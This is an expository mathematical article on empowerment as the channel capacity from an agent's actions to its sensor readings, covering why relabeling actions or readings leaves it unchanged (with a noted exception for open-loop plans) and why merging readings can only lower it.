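# Empowerment under Relabeling and Coarse-Graining: What the Data-Processing Inequality Guarantees

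## Empowerment as the capacity of a channel from actions to sensor readings

Empowerment measures, in bits, how much an agent (an animal, person, robot or program) can influence what it later perceives. If its actions make no difference to what it later perceives, its empowerment is zero. If it can reliably bring about either of two situations that it can tell apart, its empowerment is one bit, and each further bit doubles the number of such situations. Researchers in artificial intelligence and theoretical biology use empowerment as a formal proxy for control, and some build artificial agents that seek out states where it is high.

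Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005 in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*. They wanted a utility function (a rule that scores situations as better or worse) that would not have to be redesigned for every task. They noticed that very different kinds of advantage all involve having options. A chimpanzee with high status has more choice of mates, a person with money can engage in more activities, and strong players of the board game Othello try to keep many moves available. They used information theory, the mathematics of communication that Claude Shannon founded in 1948, to define an option precisely.

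### From action to reading

Suppose the world, including the agent's own body, is in some state *r*. The agent takes an action *a*. The world moves to a new state *r′*, perhaps with some randomness, and a sensor turns the new state into a reading *s*. "Sensor" here covers any rule that produces the reading: it may be noisy, and it may ignore most of the state. The probability of each reading after each action is then

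$$p(s\mid a,r)=\sum_{r'}p(s\mid r')\,p(r'\mid a,r).$$

The factor *p(r′|a,r)* describes the world, and *p(s|r′)* describes the sensor. Together they give a table with one row for each action and one column for each reading. Information theorists call such a table a channel because the same mathematics describes a telegraph line, where the symbol that comes out may differ from the one that went in. In empowerment, the agent is at both ends of the channel, sending through the world with its actions and receiving with its sensor.

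The next step is to say how much a channel can carry. Entropy measures uncertainty. For a reading *S* it is

$$H(S)=-\sum_s p(s)\log_2 p(s),$$

which is 0 when one reading is certain, 1 bit for a fair coin and 2 bits for four equally likely readings. No distribution over *k* readings has more entropy than the uniform one, whose entropy is log₂ *k*. Conditional entropy is the uncertainty about the reading that remains, on average, for someone who knows which action the agent took:

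$$H(S\mid A)=-\sum_a p(a)\sum_s p(s\mid a)\log_2 p(s\mid a).$$

Mutual information is the difference between the two,

$$I(A;S)=H(S)-H(S\mid A),$$

the average number of bits by which knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the reading. It depends on the table and also on *p(a)*, how often the agent takes each action. Channel capacity removes the second dependence by taking the largest mutual information that any choice of *p(a)* can produce. The empowerment of a state *r* is the capacity of the channel that starts there:

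$$\mathfrak{E}(r)=\max_{p(a)} I(A;S\mid r).$$

The survey *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) calls this state-dependent empowerment and distinguishes it from the capacity of a single table averaged over all starting states, which can be zero even when particular states have high empowerment. Only the state-dependent number can rank one situation above another, so it is the relevant one for measuring power.

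### Four actions, with and without noise

For example, an agent might have four buttons and a sensor with four possible readings, where button 1 always produces reading 1, button 2 always produces reading 2, and so on. The button determines the reading, so *H(S|A)* = 0 and the mutual information equals *H(S)*. The agent maximizes *H(S)* by pressing each button a quarter of the time, which makes the readings equally likely. The capacity is therefore log₂ 4 = 2 bits.

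The argument works for any deterministic world, meaning one in which each action has exactly one result. There *H(S|A)* is always zero. The most the agent can do is make all the readings within its reach equally likely, for which it need only pick one action for each reachable reading and choose among those actions evenly. So

$$\mathfrak{E}(r)=\log_2(\text{number of distinguishable readings reachable from } r).$$

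Extra actions don't increase empowerment if the agent can't distinguish their results from those of its other actions. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of an agent with a hundred actions that all lead to the same sensor reading. Because the agent can distinguish only one outcome, its empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0 bits.

Now add noise. Arrange the four readings in a ring and let each button give its own reading or the next one round, with probability 1/2 each:

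| | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Reading 3 | Reading 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Action 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Action 3 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Action 4 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |

This is a small version of the "noisy typewriter", a common textbook example of channel capacity (see Trîmbiţaş, 2012, *Channel Capacity*). Each button gives one of two readings with equal probability, so *H(S|A)* = 1 bit however often the agent presses each button. *H(S)* cannot exceed 2 bits, and the mutual information is therefore at most 2 − 1 = 1 bit. Pressing all four buttons equally often reaches that limit, so the capacity is 1 bit.

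All four readings are still reachable, so counting them would give 2 bits, but the noise reduces empowerment to 1 bit. When the agent presses the buttons evenly, the reading has 2 bits of uncertainty, and 1 of those comes from chance, which the agent cannot control. An equal amount of information about the action is lost, since reading 2, for example, may have come from action 1 or action 2. *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024), a primer on measures of this kind, describes empowerment as including only information that is both actionable and perceivable.

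The agent can also reach 1 bit on the ring by using only buttons 1 and 3. Button 1 gives reading 1 or 2, and button 3 gives reading 3 or 4. These results never overlap, so the 1 bit corresponds to a choice between two perfectly reliable options.

Capacity is the highest rate at which a sender can transmit with an arbitrarily small chance of error over many uses of a channel, as Scarlett (2023) proves step by step in *CS3236 Lecture Notes #4*. Suppose an agent has two buttons and two possible readings, and 11% of presses give the wrong reading. The capacity is 1 minus the binary entropy of 0.11, or about half a bit per press. Over a thousand presses, the agent could send roughly 500 bits almost without error, but on a single press it gets the reading it wants 89% of the time. An agent usually acts only once from a given state, so in a noisy world its empowerment is better read as an effective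 number of options than as a list of outcomes it can guarantee.

Tables without such symmetry usually have no simple formula for the capacity, so researchers compute it with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. The algorithm starts with equal probabilities for all actions. It then compares each row of the table with the average row, shifts probability towards the actions whose rows differ most from it, and repeats until the capacity estimate converges.

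### What the agent could do

The ring also shows why empowerment does not depend on how the agent behaves. An agent that always presses button 1 has zero mutual information between its actions and its readings, because its action never varies. An agent that picks button 1 or 2 with equal probability gets readings 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. These readings have an entropy of 1.5 bits, of which 1 bit remains once the button is known, so the mutual information is half a bit. Picking button 1 or 3 with equal probability gives 1 bit. Although their mutual information differs with their behaviour, all three agents have an empowerment of 1 bit, because they stand in the same place with the same buttons and capacity depends only on the table.

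From the start, Klyubin and colleagues used "empowerment" to mean the agent's potential to change the world, as opposed to the change it actually makes. *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) describes the calculation as taking out the agent's controller and studying the "empty shell" that remains. Writers have since used the word for both quantities, which causes some confusion. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) separates the two. Potential empowerment is the most that any policy could achieve from a state, and only this quantity is a capacity. Effective empowerment is the information that a particular set of policies does transmit. A hiker on a summit has high potential empowerment because there are many trails to choose from, and exercises that choice by walking down one of them.

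The table has to describe what would happen if the agent took each action, so it must come from interventions. Records of past behaviour can mislead. Suppose it rains exactly when the sky is dark, which is half of all days, and someone puts up an umbrella on exactly those days. In the records, umbrella and rain share a full bit of information. But if the person puts up the umbrella at random, rain is equally likely with or without it, so both rows of the table are the same and the capacity is zero.

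Salge and colleagues therefore define empowerment using Judea Pearl's notion of causal influence, which distinguishes observing a variable's value from setting it. The 2008 paper achieves the same effect by choosing actions at random, independently of everything else in the system, so that any correlation between the actions and later readings must be caused by the actions. Experiments are unnecessary in a simulation where the modeller can observe the entire state at successive steps, because ordinary data are then enough to recover the table.

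### Several steps, planned or responsive

One action often reveals little about a situation, so Klyubin and colleagues defined empowerment for *n* steps. The input becomes a whole sequence of actions and the output is the reading at the end:

$$\mathfrak{E}_n(r)=\max_{p(a_1,\dots,a_n)} I(A_1,\dots,A_n;S_n\mid r).$$

In this open-loop version, the agent chooses the whole action sequence in advance and carries it out without using sensor readings along the way. Each sequence acts as a single action, so everything above still applies.

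The first illustration was an infinite square grid. The agent can stay put or move to any of the four neighbouring cells, and its sensor gives its position. After *n* steps it can be in any of 2*n*² + 2*n* + 1 cells, which is 5 after one step, 13 after two and 61 after five. Its five-step empowerment is therefore log₂ 61, or about 5.93 bits. There are 5⁵ = 3,125 five-step action sequences, but many end in the same cell. Walls make empowerment depend on position. In a ten-by-ten maze, one-step empowerment ranged from 1 bit in cells with only one exit, where the agent can stay or leave, to log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits in cells open on every side.

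An agent that fixes its actions in advance has less control when chance events affect the outcome along the way. Suppose an agent sees a coin toss and then presses one of two buttons, and a lamp lights only if the button matches the coin. If the agent had to choose before the toss, the lamp would light half the time whichever button it chose, so its empowerment over the lamp would be 0 bits. If it can look at the coin first, it can turn the lamp on or off at will, so its empowerment is 1 bit. Closed-loop empowerment takes such responses into account.

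The mathematics needs some care here, because once actions respond to readings, ordinary mutual information counts influence in both directions. Unplug the lamp and let the agent go on pressing the button that matches the coin. Its actions and readings still share 1 bit, all of it because the coin determined the button. Capdepuy (2010), in *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours*, avoided the problem by using directed information, a quantity that the information theorist James Massey had defined in 1990 on the basis of earlier work by Hans Marko. It adds up, step by step, what the actions so far tell an observer about the next reading beyond what the earlier readings already told:

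$$I(A^n\to S^n)=\sum_{i=1}^{n} I(A_1,\dots,A_i;\,S_i\mid S_1,\dots,S_{i-1}).$$

For the unplugged lamp both terms are zero, because the actions do not affect the coin and, given the coin, do not affect a lamp that is always off. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) restates a conservation law by which the mutual information between two sequences equals the directed information from actions to readings plus the flow from readings back to actions. Here the entire bit lies in the backward flow. With the lamp plugged in, an agent that always matched the coin would still transmit nothing, because the lamp would light every time. The lamp's term rises to 1 bit if the agent matches the coin on a random half of its presses and mismatches it on the rest. Massey's directed information was a natural choice because it characterises the capacity of channels whose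 sender receives feedback, as *Directed Information* (Tsur, Sabag and colleagues, 2026) explains in detail.

Closed-loop empowerment is the largest directed information achievable by a policy that can base each action on everything the agent has observed so far. This maximisation, too, only scores the state and does not predict what the agent will do. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) point out in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* that closed-loop empowerment is never smaller than open-loop empowerment. This holds because the allowed policies include action sequences chosen without feedback, and the full sequence of readings includes the final one.

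Capdepuy's formula differs from the 2005 formula in two ways. It lets the agent respond to its readings, and it counts the whole record of readings instead of only the last. In the grid, a full record of positions reveals every move, so all 3,125 five-step sequences become distinguishable and the empowerment is about 11.6 bits instead of 5.93. Because nothing in the grid is random, being able to respond adds nothing, and the entire increase comes from counting the earlier readings.

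Researchers disagree about how much feedback matters in practice. Salge and colleagues expected it to make little difference in most scenarios while requiring considerably more computation. The experiments in *Variational Intrinsic Control* (2016) suggest that it does matter in worlds with a lot of chance. In a "dangerous" grid world, open-loop scoring badly underestimated empowerment and drew agents towards states with little of it, while agents scored on closed-loop behaviour preferred the centre of the grid. The lamp example suggests how both views could be right, for different kinds of world.

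### Universal, and still dependent on a sensor

Klyubin and colleagues called their measure universal because the same formula applies to any agent in any environment and needs only a table of probabilities. They called it task-independent because no goal or reward enters the formula. They added that the measure does not depend on what the actions and states mean. The claim that real organisms seek empowerment, or would benefit from doing so, is a separate hypothesis, and Salge and colleagues made clear that the evidence for it was not conclusive.

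None of this makes the number independent of how someone sets up the problem. In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* the sensor is simply given. A companion paper that the same authors published in 2005, *Empowerment*, is more open about the difficulty. Is turning a page with the left hand a different action from turning it with the right? If the reading consists only of the page that is visible afterwards, the two have the same result, and the choice of hand is worth 0 bits. If the reading includes the feeling of the moving hand, the choice is worth 1 bit. The authors settled the matter by counting whatever the agent itself perceives. That is a reasonable convention for an animal, whose senses come with its body, and less help to a modeller who has to write the sensor down. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) makes the choice explicit: there the sensor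 is a matrix that picks out the parts of the future state that the agent seeks to control. (With continuous states like these, the capacity can also be infinite unless the sensor has some noise.)

The page turns in the same way whichever reading the modeller picks, but the empowerment is 0 bits or 1 depending on that choice. The capacity is computed from a table that combines the effects of the world and the sensor, and the table alone isn't enough to tell what each contributed. How much of the empowerment comes from the world, and how much from the way someone has described it?

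## Why renaming actions or readings changes nothing, and one renaming that does

If a modeller numbers the buttons in a different order, or writes "dark" instead of "reading 3", the empowerment of every state stays the same. Empowerment is a channel capacity, which depends only on the numbers in the channel table, and these renamings at most reorder the table's rows or columns. The proof takes a few lines and extends to some changes of description that go beyond renaming, but it fails for one kind of renaming that looks just as harmless.

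### Moving rows and columns

Fix a starting state. Written out in full, the mutual information between action and reading is one sum over the cells of the table:

$$I(A;S)=\sum_{a,s} p(a)\,p(s\mid a)\,\log_2\frac{p(s\mid a)}{\sum_{a'}p(a')\,p(s\mid a')}.$$

Giving each reading a distinct new name moves the columns of the table but leaves their numbers intact. The sum has the same terms in a different order, so the mutual information is the same for any action probabilities. Renaming actions moves the rows, and the action probabilities must move with them. If button 1 becomes button 4, the agent must press 4 as often as it used to press 1, and then the terms are again the same. The new table therefore allows every value of mutual information that the old one did. It allows no others because the same argument applies to the reverse renaming, so the two maxima are equal.

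An agent that doesn't adjust to a relabeling may well lose information. On the ring of four noisy buttons, pressing buttons 1 and 3 equally often transmits 1 bit. If someone swaps the labels on buttons 2 and 3 and the agent keeps pressing "1" and "3", it is using two neighbouring buttons and transmits half a bit. This loss doesn't affect empowerment, which is a maximum over all ways of pressing the buttons. For the same reason, a keyboard with shuffled keys has the same empowerment as a working one. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues treat this insensitivity as a failure mode for machines meant to assist people.

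When empowerment is computed over several steps, each row is a whole action sequence, so the 3,125 five-step sequences in the grid can be reordered in any way without changing the result. The names can also differ between starting states, because 𝔈(*r*) depends only on the table for *r*. In the maze, a modeller could name the moves by compass direction in one cell and by distance from the exit in the next, and every cell would keep its one-step empowerment and its rank. The names of the world's states don't matter either, because the formula for *p(s|a,r)* sums over all the intermediate states.

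Renaming readings is guaranteed to leave empowerment unchanged only if the renaming is the same for every action. Suppose two buttons both turn on a lamp, and the modeller writes "on" after the left button and "lit" after the right one. Empowerment rises from 0 bits to 1 bit because the reading now records which button was pressed. The modeller has changed the sensor rather than just renamed its readings.

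*An Informational Parsimony Perspective on Symmetry-Based Structure Extraction* (Charvin, Catenacci Volpi and Polani, 2024) studies pairs of renamings, one for the inputs and one for the outputs, that together leave the table unchanged. Moving every button and every reading one place round the ring is such a pair. There are 24 × 24 = 576 ways to rename four buttons and four readings, and only 8 of them (four rotations and four reflections) reproduce the ring's table. The 576 renamings give 72 different tables, including the original, and each has a capacity of 1 bit, so empowerment is the same under all of them. *Structure and Information Parsimony* (Charvin, 2026) uses the table-preserving pairs to describe the structure of a particular agent's link between action and sensation, and these 8 are the renamings that matter for that purpose.

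### Copies and coin tosses

Listing the same action twice also leaves empowerment unchanged. Let *b′* be a copy of *b*, with an identical row in the table. Whatever probabilities the agent uses on the longer list, it can add the probability of *b′* to that of *b* and drop the copy. Each reading is then as likely as before, so *H(S)* is the same, and the two rows have the same entropy, so *H(S|A)* is the same too. The shorter list therefore allows every value of mutual information that the longer one does. The reverse also holds, because the agent can choose never to use *b′*.

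*Variational Intrinsic Control* makes the same point with three options, one that always leads to state 1 and two that always lead to state 2. An agent that wants the most varied behaviour should choose the first option half the time, and it can divide the other half between the remaining two however it likes. Charvin and colleagues study the most compressed description of a channel's inputs that keeps all the information about the output. They prove that it merges exactly those inputs whose rows are identical, so a copied action and the original count as one action.

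Adding an action whose row is a weighted average of other rows does not raise the capacity either. Suppose one button always gives X, a second always gives Y, and a third gives X 70% of the time and Y otherwise. Instead of pressing the third button, the agent could toss a weighted coin to choose between the first two. X and Y would come up as often as before, so *H(S)* would not change, but *H(S|A)* could only fall, because each of those two buttons has a certain outcome. The agent does at least as well without the third button, so the capacity is still 1 bit.

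These results depend on maximising over *p(a)*. Some methods skip this step, commonly by giving every action the same probability. Capdepuy mentions one such measure, the "effective information" of Tononi and Sporns, and calls the choice rather arbitrary. With equal probabilities, duplicating an action can change the result. If there is one button for X and one for Y, pressing them equally often gives 1 bit. If there are three buttons for X and one for Y, pressing all four equally often gives X three quarters of the time, and the entropy of the reading falls to 0.811 bits. With ninety-nine buttons for X, it falls to 0.08 bits, although the agent can still choose between X and Y.

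This matters even when nobody adds copies by hand, because different sequences of actions often have the same result. In the open grid, 221 of the 3,125 five-step sequences bring the agent back to where it started, while only one takes it five cells north. If all the sequences are equally likely, the mutual information is 5.07 bits, compared with an empowerment of 5.93. The agent can reach the same cells in both cases, and the 0.86-bit difference arises only because more routes lead to some cells than to others.

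The shortcut does less harm when the actions can be adapted to it. In one of its grid-world experiments, *Variational Intrinsic Control* gives 30 options equal and fixed probabilities, but the agent learns the policy for each option and earns more reward when the options end in different places, so learning tends to spread them out. In a noise-free world with seven reachable cells, the most even arrangement would send four options to each of five cells and five options to each of the other two. The entropy of the final cell would then be 2.800 bits, against a maximum of log₂ 7 ≈ 2.807.

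On the output side, the counterpart of a copied action is a reading that someone splits at random. Suppose that whenever the reading is X, the sensor also tosses a coin and records "X-heads" or "X-tails". Call the result of the toss *C*. The chain rule for mutual information divides what the pair tells an observer about the action into two parts:

$$I(A;S,C)=I(A;S)+I(A;C\mid S).$$

The last term is the information the toss adds about the action for someone who already knows the reading. Given the reading, the toss doesn't depend on the action, so this term is zero. That holds for every choice of *p(a)*, so the maximum is the same with or without the coin. In the example with one button each for X and Y, there are now three possible readings, with probabilities 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. Their entropy is 1.5 bits, half a bit of which remains once the button is known, so the empowerment is still 1 bit.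 A measure that counted reachable readings would rise from two to three.

The coin may be biased, and its bias may depend on the reading but not directly on the action. If two buttons both give X, but one always comes with heads and the other with tails, the toss reveals which button the agent pressed. Then *I(A;C|S)* can be as large as 1 bit, and recording the toss raises empowerment by that amount.

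### Swapping two names at one place

The renaming that changes empowerment involves two steps and a random event. At the first step, a coin flip sends the agent to place *u* or place *v*, whatever the agent does. At the second step, the agent has two actions, *a* and *b*. From either place, *a* leads to X and *b* leads to Y, and the final reading shows which occurred. Open-loop empowerment for the final reading is 1 bit, because choosing *a* in advance always leads to X and choosing *b* always leads to Y.

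If we swap the names *a* and *b* at *v* only, the action that leads to Y there is called *a* and the action that leads to X is called *b*. An agent that decides on *a* in advance then gets X if the coin sends it to *u* and Y if the coin sends it to *v*. An agent that decides on *b* gets the reverse. Both rows of the table are now (1/2, 1/2), so open-loop empowerment is 0 bits.

Yet the swap only moves two labels and doesn't change the usual decision problem, in which the agent sees where it is before it acts. At each place, one action still leads to X and another leads to Y, so the agent can get as much reward as before, whatever the rewards for reaching X and Y.

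If the coin is biased, only part of the empowerment is lost. If it sends the agent to *v* only 11% of the time, each button gives the wrong reading on 11% of presses after the swap, and open-loop empowerment is still about half a bit. With more actions, the loss can exceed one bit. Suppose there are sixteen actions, sixteen outcomes, and sixteen equally likely places, and the action names at each place are shifted by one relative to the place before. The agent can reach any outcome from any place, so its empowerment at each place is 4 bits, but its open-loop empowerment is zero.

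The earlier proof doesn't apply because it covers one-to-one renamings of whole sequences, and the swap isn't one. After the swap, "press *a* at the second step" corresponds to the old plan "press *a* at *u* and *b* at *v*", which isn't available to an agent that commits to its actions in advance. This problem depends on the chance event. In a deterministic world, such as the grid or the maze, the starting state and the actions so far fix the agent's place at every step. The old names in a sequence can then be recovered from the new ones, one step at a time, so the modeller can give each place its own action names without changing open-loop empowerment at any horizon.

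The "dangerous" grid world in *Variational Intrinsic Control* has much the same structure as this example. Its cells alternate between two types, like a chessboard. Only left and right are safe on one type, and only up and down on the other. Any other action sends the agent to a corner from which it seldom escapes. Safe moves sometimes fail, so an agent that has committed to a sequence soon loses track of which type of cell it is on and makes an unsafe move. This is why open-loop empowerment inside the square fell as the sequences grew from one step to six.

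Suppose the modeller names the moves differently, so that "forward" means right on one colour and up on the other, while "back" means left or down. The world is the same, but no sequence of forwards and backs can now send the agent to the corner. From the middle of a large square, six forwards and six backs end in different cells unless every move fails. Unless failures are very common, the choice between those two sequences alone gives an agent that never looks nearly 1 bit of empowerment. So at least part of the collapse came from naming the moves by compass direction.

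### Letting the agent look

If the agent may look before it presses, it has four plans for the second step. The table gives the chance of ending at X under each.

| Plan | Original names | Names swapped at *v* |
|---|---|---|
| *a* at *u*, *a* at *v* | 1 | 1/2 |
| *a* at *u*, *b* at *v* | 1/2 | 1 |
| *b* at *u*, *a* at *v* | 1/2 | 0 |
| *b* at *u*, *b* at *v* | 0 | 1/2 |

Both columns contain the same four numbers in a different order, so the first proof applies again, with plans in place of actions. Each version has one plan that always gives X and one that always gives Y. The other two plans are averages of these and don't increase the capacity, which is 1 bit with either set of names. An agent that can't look has only the top and bottom plans, which are the reliable ones under the original names and the useless ones after the swap.

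The same holds for closed-loop empowerment in general. Its terms have the form *I(A₁,…,Aᵢ; Sᵢ | S₁,…,Sᵢ₋₁)*. Suppose the name of each action depends in any way on the agent's record, meaning its earlier readings and actions. Given the earlier readings, the old and new names of the action sequence determine each other, so every term keeps its value. Any policy that responds to the record under the old names also does so under the new ones, so the maximum is taken over the same policies. For the coin and the two places, the first term is zero because the agent doesn't influence the coin, and the second reaches 1 bit when the agent presses *a* and *b* equally often, with or without the swap.

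Looking helps only if the renaming depends on things the agent can observe. If its sensor can't distinguish *u* from *v*, the swapped version stays at 0 bits, which is correct because the agent can't bring about X when it wants to. Open-loop empowerment is also correct for an agent that must commit in advance, such as a probe that receives its whole program before launch. It is wrong for an agent that can watch what happens and respond.

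Capdepuy gives a one-step example with the same structure as the coin and the lamp. The agent chooses 0 or 1, and the state of the world is 0 or 1 at random. The reading is 1 if the choice differs from the state and 0 if it matches. Again, the agent has 1 bit of empowerment if it sees the state and 0 bits if it doesn't. Swapping the names of the two actions in state 1 only makes the reading always equal the action, so even an agent that doesn't see the state has 1 bit.

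Another of Capdepuy's examples is a row of three cells with the actions left, stay and right. The agent is at one end or the other with equal probability. If it knows which end, its one-step empowerment is 1 bit, and if it doesn't, it is log₂ 3 − 1 ≈ 0.58 bits. Suppose we rename the actions "towards the near wall", "stay" and "away from the wall". This renaming depends on which end the agent is at, so the information the agent lacked is now built into the actions. Moving away always takes the agent to the middle cell, and the other two actions leave it at its end. The agent can now choose reliably between the middle and an end, so it has 1 bit of empowerment without knowing where it is.

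Capdepuy's thesis uses "context" for information the agent has before it starts, and "feedback" for information that arrives while the channel is in use. On feedback, the thesis mostly gives definitions and connects them to known theory. In a memoryless channel, where earlier uses don't affect later ones, feedback doesn't raise the capacity, though it can make the coding simpler. Feedback can raise the capacity of a channel with memory, and an agent's world usually has memory, because where the agent ends up after one step affects the next. According to Capdepuy, Klyubin had arrived at a quantity equivalent to Massey's without knowing Massey's work, by treating the information as coming from an extra variable outside the loop. The later chapters of the thesis set feedback aside and use either a single step or open-loop sequences. Salge and colleagues credit the thesis with an example in which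 feedback increases empowerment.

The thesis also distinguishes agents that may choose any mixture of whole sequences from agents that must choose each step independently. Requiring independent steps breaks the invariance even when each sequence always gives the same reading. Suppose an agent presses 0 or 1 twice, and 00 gives X, 11 gives Y and the two mixed sequences give Z. If it must choose its presses independently, it does best by tossing a fair coin each time, which gives 1.5 bits. Suppose the sequences are then renamed so that 00 gives X, 01 gives Y and both sequences that begin with 1 give Z. The agent can now make all three readings equally likely by starting with 0 two thirds of the time and tossing a fair coin for the second press, which gives log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. As with the two places, the renaming turns a plan the agent is allowed to use into one it isn't.

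Salge and colleagues conjecture that feedback will make little difference in most scenarios. In a deterministic world, it makes no difference to the agent's control over the final reading. Where there is chance, the difference can also depend on how the actions are named. Under the original names, the two-place example supports the conjecture, since empowerment is 1 bit with or without feedback. After the swap, it is 0 bits without feedback and 1 bit with it. A survey of scenarios could therefore support or contradict the conjecture, depending on how the modellers happened to name the actions. People often choose names that mean roughly the same thing everywhere, such as "left" or "press", and this may be why open-loop calculations have worked as well as they have.

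Both definitions remain in use. *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (2026) gives the open-loop formula and then Capdepuy's feedback version. *A Unified Bellman Equation for Causal Information and Value in Markov Decision Processes* (2017) had already extended empowerment to policies with feedback and derived a step-by-step recursion for calculating the directed information. Abel and colleagues prefer directed information because it is more general. Another reason to prefer closed-loop empowerment, for an agent that can observe the world as it acts, is that its value doesn't depend on how someone names the actions at each place.

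Capdepuy's formula also counts the readings before the final one. A modeller who cares only about the final reading can leave these out and keep the invariance by treating whole plans as the inputs, as in the table of four plans. The two methods can give different values. For example, if both buttons work at *u* but always lead to X at *v*, the empowerment with the full record is half a bit, the average of 1 bit at *u* and 0 at *v*. With the final reading alone it is log₂ 1.25 ≈ 0.32 bits, because someone who sees only X can't tell whether the agent chose it.

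## Why merging sensor readings can only lower empowerment

Relabeling keeps all sensor readings distinct, while coarse-graining merges some of them. A thermometer that shows whole degrees, for example, gives the same reading for every temperature from 20.0 to 20.9. Merging readings in any way either lowers the empowerment of a state or leaves it unchanged. This follows from the data-processing inequality because, as Buscemi (2018) explains in *Comparison of Noisy Channels and Reverse Data-Processing Theorems*, processing a received signal cannot increase the information it carries.

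### The proof

Let *A* be the action, *S* the sensor reading and *T* the merged reading. The merger computes *T* from *S* alone, so for someone who already knows *S*, the action is no further help in predicting *T*. Information theorists write this as *A → S → T* and call it a Markov chain. For any such chain,

$$I(A;T)\le I(A;S).$$

To prove it, use the chain rule to split the information that *S* and *T* jointly carry about the action, in two ways:

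$$I(A;S,T)=I(A;S)+I(A;T\mid S)=I(A;T)+I(A;S\mid T).$$

The term *I(A;T|S)* is zero because *S* already determines *T*. What remains is

$$I(A;S)-I(A;T)=I(A;S\mid T).$$

The right-hand side is the information that the discarded detail gives about the action to someone who knows the merged reading. Like all mutual information, it cannot be negative, which proves the inequality. The formula also gives the exact loss for any given *p(a)*.

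Empowerment is the maximum over *p(a)*, so one more step is necessary. Let *q* be the choice of action probabilities that transmits most through the merged sensor. Writing 𝔈 with the sensor as a subscript, we have

$$\mathfrak{E}_T=I_q(A;T)\le I_q(A;S)\le \mathfrak{E}_S.$$

The last inequality holds because 𝔈 with the original sensor is a maximum over all choices, including *q*.

The data-processing inequality gives a second proof that relabeling readings leaves empowerment unchanged. If *T* is a one-to-one renaming of *S*, each can be computed from the other, so applying the inequality in both directions shows that the two sensors have equal capacity.

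In the channel table, merging two readings means adding their columns together. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (Tsiokos, 2026) builds this step into its definition of empowerment. An output lens assigns an output to each state of the world, and the calculation adds the probabilities of all states with the same output before finding the capacity. In the paper's simulations, the output is sometimes a position alone and sometimes the position together with the agent's resource level and one further variable. From the same starting state and over the same number of steps, the position alone can never give a higher score than the combined output.

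Tsiokos also allows only action sequences whose total cost fits the agent's initial budget. Merging readings still cannot raise empowerment under this restriction, because the inequality holds for each *p(a)* and therefore for the maximum over any restricted set of them. For the same reason, merging cannot raise measures that skip the maximum and give every action the same probability. Renaming action sequences, however, can raise the score of an agent that must choose each step independently.

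The rule for merging must be the same whatever the agent did. The modeller who wrote "on" after the left button and "lit" after the right one broke this condition, and empowerment rose from 0 bits to 1. The inequality also doesn't cover adding a second camera, because the new picture comes from the world and not from the old reading. *Data processing makes POVMs coarser and observational entropies larger* (2022) makes the same distinction in quantum physics, where processing the outcomes of measurements cannot add to the information that the measurements have already extracted.

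### When a merger costs nothing

Merging leaves empowerment unchanged exactly when some *p(a)* that achieves capacity for the original sensor gives *I(A;S|T)* = 0, meaning that *S* adds no information about the action once *T* is known. Under such a *p(a)*, the merged sensor transmits as much as the original, so its capacity cannot be lower. Conversely, if the two capacities are equal, all the terms in the line of inequalities above are equal, so *q* also achieves capacity for the original sensor and the merger loses no information under *q*.

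The modeller can test whether merging readings 1 and 2 preserves empowerment by comparing their odds under different actions. The odds of 1 against 2 must be the same for every action that the agent uses and that can produce at least one of the two readings. The sensor that recorded "X-heads" or "X-tails" after a fair coin toss passes this test because the odds are even whatever the agent did, so merging the two readings back into X does not lower empowerment. A merger also passes if only one of the actions in use can produce the merged reading.

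### How much a merger can cost

Now let *p\** be a capacity-achieving choice for the original sensor. The merged sensor's capacity is at least what it transmits under *p\**, so the loss of empowerment is at most *I(A;S|T)* calculated there. That quantity can't exceed *H(S|T)*, the uncertainty about the original reading that remains once the merged one is known. If the merger combines at most *m* readings into any one, this uncertainty is at most log₂ *m*. So

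$$\mathfrak{E}_S-\mathfrak{E}_T\le I(A;S\mid T)\le H(S\mid T)\le \log_2 m.$$

Merging readings in pairs thus lowers empowerment by at most 1 bit, and merging them in groups of eight lowers it by at most 3 bits. The limit is lower if the merged readings are rare. If only one group contains more than one reading, and that group occurs with probability *P* under *p\**, the loss is at most *P* log₂ *m*.

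Csaky (2026), in the working draft *Prediction and Empowerment*, bounds the difference in capacity between any two descriptions of the same outcome, whether or not one is a merger of the other. The capacity for the first description, *V*, can exceed the capacity for the second, *W*, by at most *H(V|W)*, and can fall short of it by at most *H(W|V)*. Each entropy is taken at the action probabilities that make it largest. For a merger, the original reading determines the merged one, so the entropy of the merged reading given the original is zero, and the data-processing inequality follows as a special case. The bound also covers the modeller with two words for a lit lamp. Knowing that the lamp is on leaves up to 1 bit of uncertainty about which word appears, which matches the 1-bit rise in empowerment. The proof is the chain-rule calculation above, and it still works if we evaluate the entropies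 only at capacity-achieving action probabilities, which usually gives a tighter bound.

*Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) considers only deterministic worlds. In such a world, a merger that reduces the number of reachable readings from *N* to *K* lowers empowerment by log₂(*N*/*K*) bits. On the open grid, 61 cells are within reach in five steps. A sensor that shows only the row has 11 possible readings, so empowerment falls from 5.93 to 3.46 bits, a loss of 2.47. The bound allows a loss of up to 3.46 bits, because the longest row contains 11 of the reachable cells. The bound is exact when every merged reading combines the same number of reachable ones. With four reliable buttons and four readings, for example, any merger into two pairs lowers empowerment from 2 bits to 1.

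The bound also limits how much empowerment an agent can lose by choosing a state with a coarse sensor. Suppose the agent moves to the state that scores highest on merged readings. Each state's score on the original readings is higher by between 0 and log₂ *m* bits, so the best state on the original readings can beat the chosen one by at most log₂ *m* bits. Csaky proves more generally that, for any two objectives, the option that maximizes one falls short of the other's maximum by at most the range of their difference over all the options. A small difference at the chosen option alone does not guarantee a small loss, because the difference could be large at a rejected option.

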